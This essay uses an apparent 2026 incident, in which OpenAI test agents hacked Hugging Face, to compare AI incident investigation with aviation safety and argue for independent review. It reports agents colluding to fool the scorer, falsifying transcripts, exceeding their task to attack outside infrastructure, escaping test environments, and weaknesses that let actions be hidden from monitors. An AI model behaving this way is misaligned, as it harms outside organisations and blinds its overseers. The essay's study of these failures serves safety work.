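Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Part of the difficulty was that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so an alarm during one is easy to explain away. The warnings also stayed with separate teams. OpenAI conceded in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the leaders handling the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. United's 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles similarly failed to reach TWA's pilots, although they worked for a different airline, while both of these teams worked for OpenAI.

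Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at their network, where they found evidence of stolen Hugging Face login details. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel those details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

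OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since used this incident to improve its monitoring, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would catch a different incident.

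### Evidence

The investigators had far more evidence than most crash investigators do. OpenAI had recorded the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that this covered a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on their main message board from 7 to 13 July.

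Some of these agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, a problem that air crash investigators don't face with wreckage. The agents did this because they assumed the software scoring the test would read the transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. All the ones the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no sign that agents had deleted messages, but they could not rule it out. Agents had administrator control of the system that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the following day.

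On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped running the model behind most of the attack, an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was sensible containment, but it makes it harder for anyone to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions, the way the Farnborough engineers did with a second Comet.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

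OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. It also invited METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found the staff forthcoming.

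OpenAI decided what the outside investigators would examine. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's response and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore study what the agents did but not why OpenAI had missed the warnings. Under the same limits, the NTSB could not have examined how the FAA handled the warnings before the Potomac collision.

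OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they pointed out, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by those conclusions, but admitted that some of their drafting decisions were affected by knowing that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't depend on Boeing's goodwill to get into the next investigation. One reader, commenting on the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such terms. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and a law to compel it after serious incidents if companies would not agree.

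Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another described a plainly malicious act so mildly that its account was misleading. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also said they couldn't have finished in the time available without AI help. Future investigators will probably also have to choose between relying on AI and not finishing in time, and would be in a stronger position with a model from a different developer.

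### What the reports found

Both reports came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. That was quick by the standards of aviation, where a final crash report can take a year. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outsiders' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents had been set hacking problems, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and began working together to fool the scoring software. According to Greenblatt (2026), they needed less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any problem in the test. They kept going because they expected the software to check how they had obtained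 their answers. OpenAI had not included that check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. Others called it unethical and refused. OpenAI thought its training had contributed, because the training had sometimes rewarded models for finding improper shortcuts. OpenAI had also switched off protections that are present in the versions of the models its customers use. In tests after the incident, restoring some of those protections reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100.

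The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents cheated. OpenAI said a primary driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer, so the remedy depends on the motive. Both reports agree that impossible problems pushed agents towards cheating, and OpenAI has begun training its models to report a broken task or stop.

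Later disclosures suggest that OpenAI investigated this incident far more openly than most of the others. In October, Forlini (2026) reported on cases involving financial, medical and government data in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

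Other developers have had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as far back as April. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had believed their test environments were more isolated than they were, and the public depended on them to report the failures. When a cargo door fails on one airliner, a regulator can check every other manufacturer's doors, but no agency has a comparable duty to check AI developers' test environments.

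### The pauses and restarts

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The most serious alarms summon staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also moved risky work into more isolated environments and gave named people authority to stop and restart it.

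These changes resemble a manufacturer's service bulletin, because no regulator had made them compulsory. The company also decided for itself when to stop and restart training:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the model mainly responsible for the attack |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
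| 28 August | It starts the largest run |
| 20 September | A research model in training reaches the internet through a configuration error |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training and testing its most capable models |
| 1 October | It resumes |

OpenAI said it used the August pause to strengthen and test its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributed the pause to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in the company's policy. The largest run began two days after OpenAI published its findings, and just over three weeks later another OpenAI model escaped.

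California says the second pause lasted five days, but OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, said it had resumed training 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI probably counted from the incident on 20 September and the state from the announcement.

Even five days may have been enough, because engineers can correct a configuration error much faster than Boeing could redesign and certify flight software. A better objection is that nobody independent had to agree that the danger was over, whereas the FAA had to be satisfied before Boeing could return the 737 MAX to service.

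Government pressure came mainly from the states. A coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that he wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. The suit could eventually lead to a binding correction, but no court has yet examined the allegations.

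A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an accident investigation. California, which is suing OpenAI, says the company answered its demand for documents with a 14-page letter about facts already made public. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), dismisses the company's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and openly, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has.

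Any company has reason to be guarded when its answers may become evidence against it. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from court cases. In the OpenAI case, the state had no separate safety investigator, so the officials who demanded the facts were also preparing to sue.

### Checking that the fix worked

OpenAI put the rebuilt server into use on 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. This first repair blocked the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, much as the Comet's modifications after the crash near Elba addressed every cause on the engineers' list. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model regained control of the server using material that earlier agents had left behind, so the danger was not confined to one model.

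Before resuming work in October, OpenAI ran a better test, in which teams of agents tried to escape from its strengthened environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then repaired. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that agents could use only in view of the monitors. OpenAI also designed the test and judged the result itself.

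One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the error in February but had not released a new version, because nobody yet knew that the error was a security risk. They released one after OpenAI reported the danger. The DC-10's improved lock had also existed for months before the Paris crash but had not been installed on the aircraft, though its manufacturer knew the danger the lock was meant to prevent.

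METR and Redwood published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Verification matters here because OpenAI is relying heavily on monitoring to prevent a repeat of what happened in July. After the Paris crash, by contrast, the FAA sent its own inspectors to look at the DC-10s.

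In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that goes further. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will have access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging the company's work, but only in models and periods of training agreed in advance. OpenAI can still withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

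### What the law requires developers to report

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to report incidents, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally demanding models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
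| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell a suitable public authority. A voluntary EU code gives its signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety plan, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

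SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

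California's definition of a reportable loss of control follows the pattern of tombstone safety, because it covers only cases that have already killed or injured someone. Aviation's rules cover accidents and also serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened. An equivalent AI law would require developers to report any unauthorised escape by an AI system that could easily have caused serious harm.

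The EU's law has a different gap, because it excludes models used only for research and development before their release. It therefore seems to cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal prototype that led the attack. The European Commission's powers over models already on the market are closer to the FAA's. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine providers that refuse.

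In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get round other organisations' security. Such monitoring would have been directly relevant in July, but the proposal leaves open who would check the developers' monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how California carries out its existing law will also affect other governments.

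### Public records and an investigation board

Anyone can look up known failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020 and inspired partly by aviation's records. Its editors rely mostly on news coverage and public submissions. Readers can use it to find earlier cases of a problem, but not to work out how often the problem happens, because it doesn't record how much people use each system. It also can't include incidents that companies keep private. If California's figures are right, 53 of OpenAI's 80 incidents were not public.

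NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots has the same problem with counting, but it receives reports from the people involved. Staff at AI companies would be more likely to send such reports to a body that could not punish them and that protected them from their employers. Reports to California under SB 53 are confidential, and from 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary with identifying details removed. That summary could be a start if the definition of an incident covers enough incidents.

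METR wants independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or worked together. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and a narrower one to supply basic facts sooner, much like the NTSB's final and preliminary reports.

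A permanent board could do this work without waiting for an invitation. To address fair concerns about exposing trade secrets or teaching attackers how to repeat a break-in, it could withhold some details from publication. It could also wait to describe a flaw until the software maker has had time to repair it. Aviation already restricts what investigators release from cockpit recordings. The board would decide what to withhold under rules set in advance, whereas OpenAI's arrangement leaves that choice to the company under investigation.

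Finding enough experts would be harder. AI companies employ many of the people who understand these systems best, and even three specialists struggled with the evidence from July. The Pennsylvania statement described the model involved as "released", although OpenAI had kept the main one for internal use. Officials who make that kind of mistake could easily order the wrong remedy.

Aviation deals with the shortage by letting the manufacturer's engineers assist, while the NTSB's own staff decide what the evidence means. An AI board could do the same if it had enough staff to challenge what the engineers told it.

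Models also change so quickly that findings may come too late. OpenAI had locked away the main model from July a month before either report appeared. If the cause was peculiar to that model, a year-long investigation would help nobody. But many of the causes lay in how the company worked. It had left monitors switched off, failed to pass on warnings, and given agents impossible tasks with no good way to stop. The lessons from those failures apply to the next model too, so a board could publish them quickly and take longer to investigate the model's training.

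A board would also need legal protection. In 2022 the American government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major computer intrusions, and in 2024 the board published a highly critical report on Microsoft. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Congress made the NTSB independent to guard against this kind of interference.

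### Which conditions for learning AI meets

The loss in July was limited, and the investigators survived it. The central dispute about AI risk is whether both will still be true of failures by more capable systems, and one recoverable incident can't settle it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

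Investigators could read the evidence, which was in some respects better than a flight recorder's. This advantage may not last, because it depends on agents writing down their reasoning and failing to tamper with the records. A copy that no agent can reach would protect the records, but it would not ensure that the reasoning in them is honest.

An AI model can run as more identical copies than any airliner fleet has aircraft. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and at that scale a rare fault could appear within days. Engineers can correct every copy of a model at once, but until they do, every copy has the same fault. Unlike aircraft with a shared defect, agents can also contribute to one another's failures. After a few agents found a way to communicate, more than a thousand joined them within days.

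AI systems largely lack stable designs, since a new model can replace the old one before investigators have finished. Developers could partly make up for this by keeping their test environments and monitoring more stable than the models, so that a lesson about containment still applies to the next model.

Regulators also mostly lack the power to order a fix, particularly for models still in development, but governments could grant it without any scientific breakthrough. They could require developers to report escapes that hurt nobody, let a regulator suspend the work that led to an escape, and allow that work to restart only after an outsider has checked the repair. OpenAI's monitoring rule already gives its own staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm or pause the work. No American regulator can keep the work paused until someone outside the company has tested the fix.
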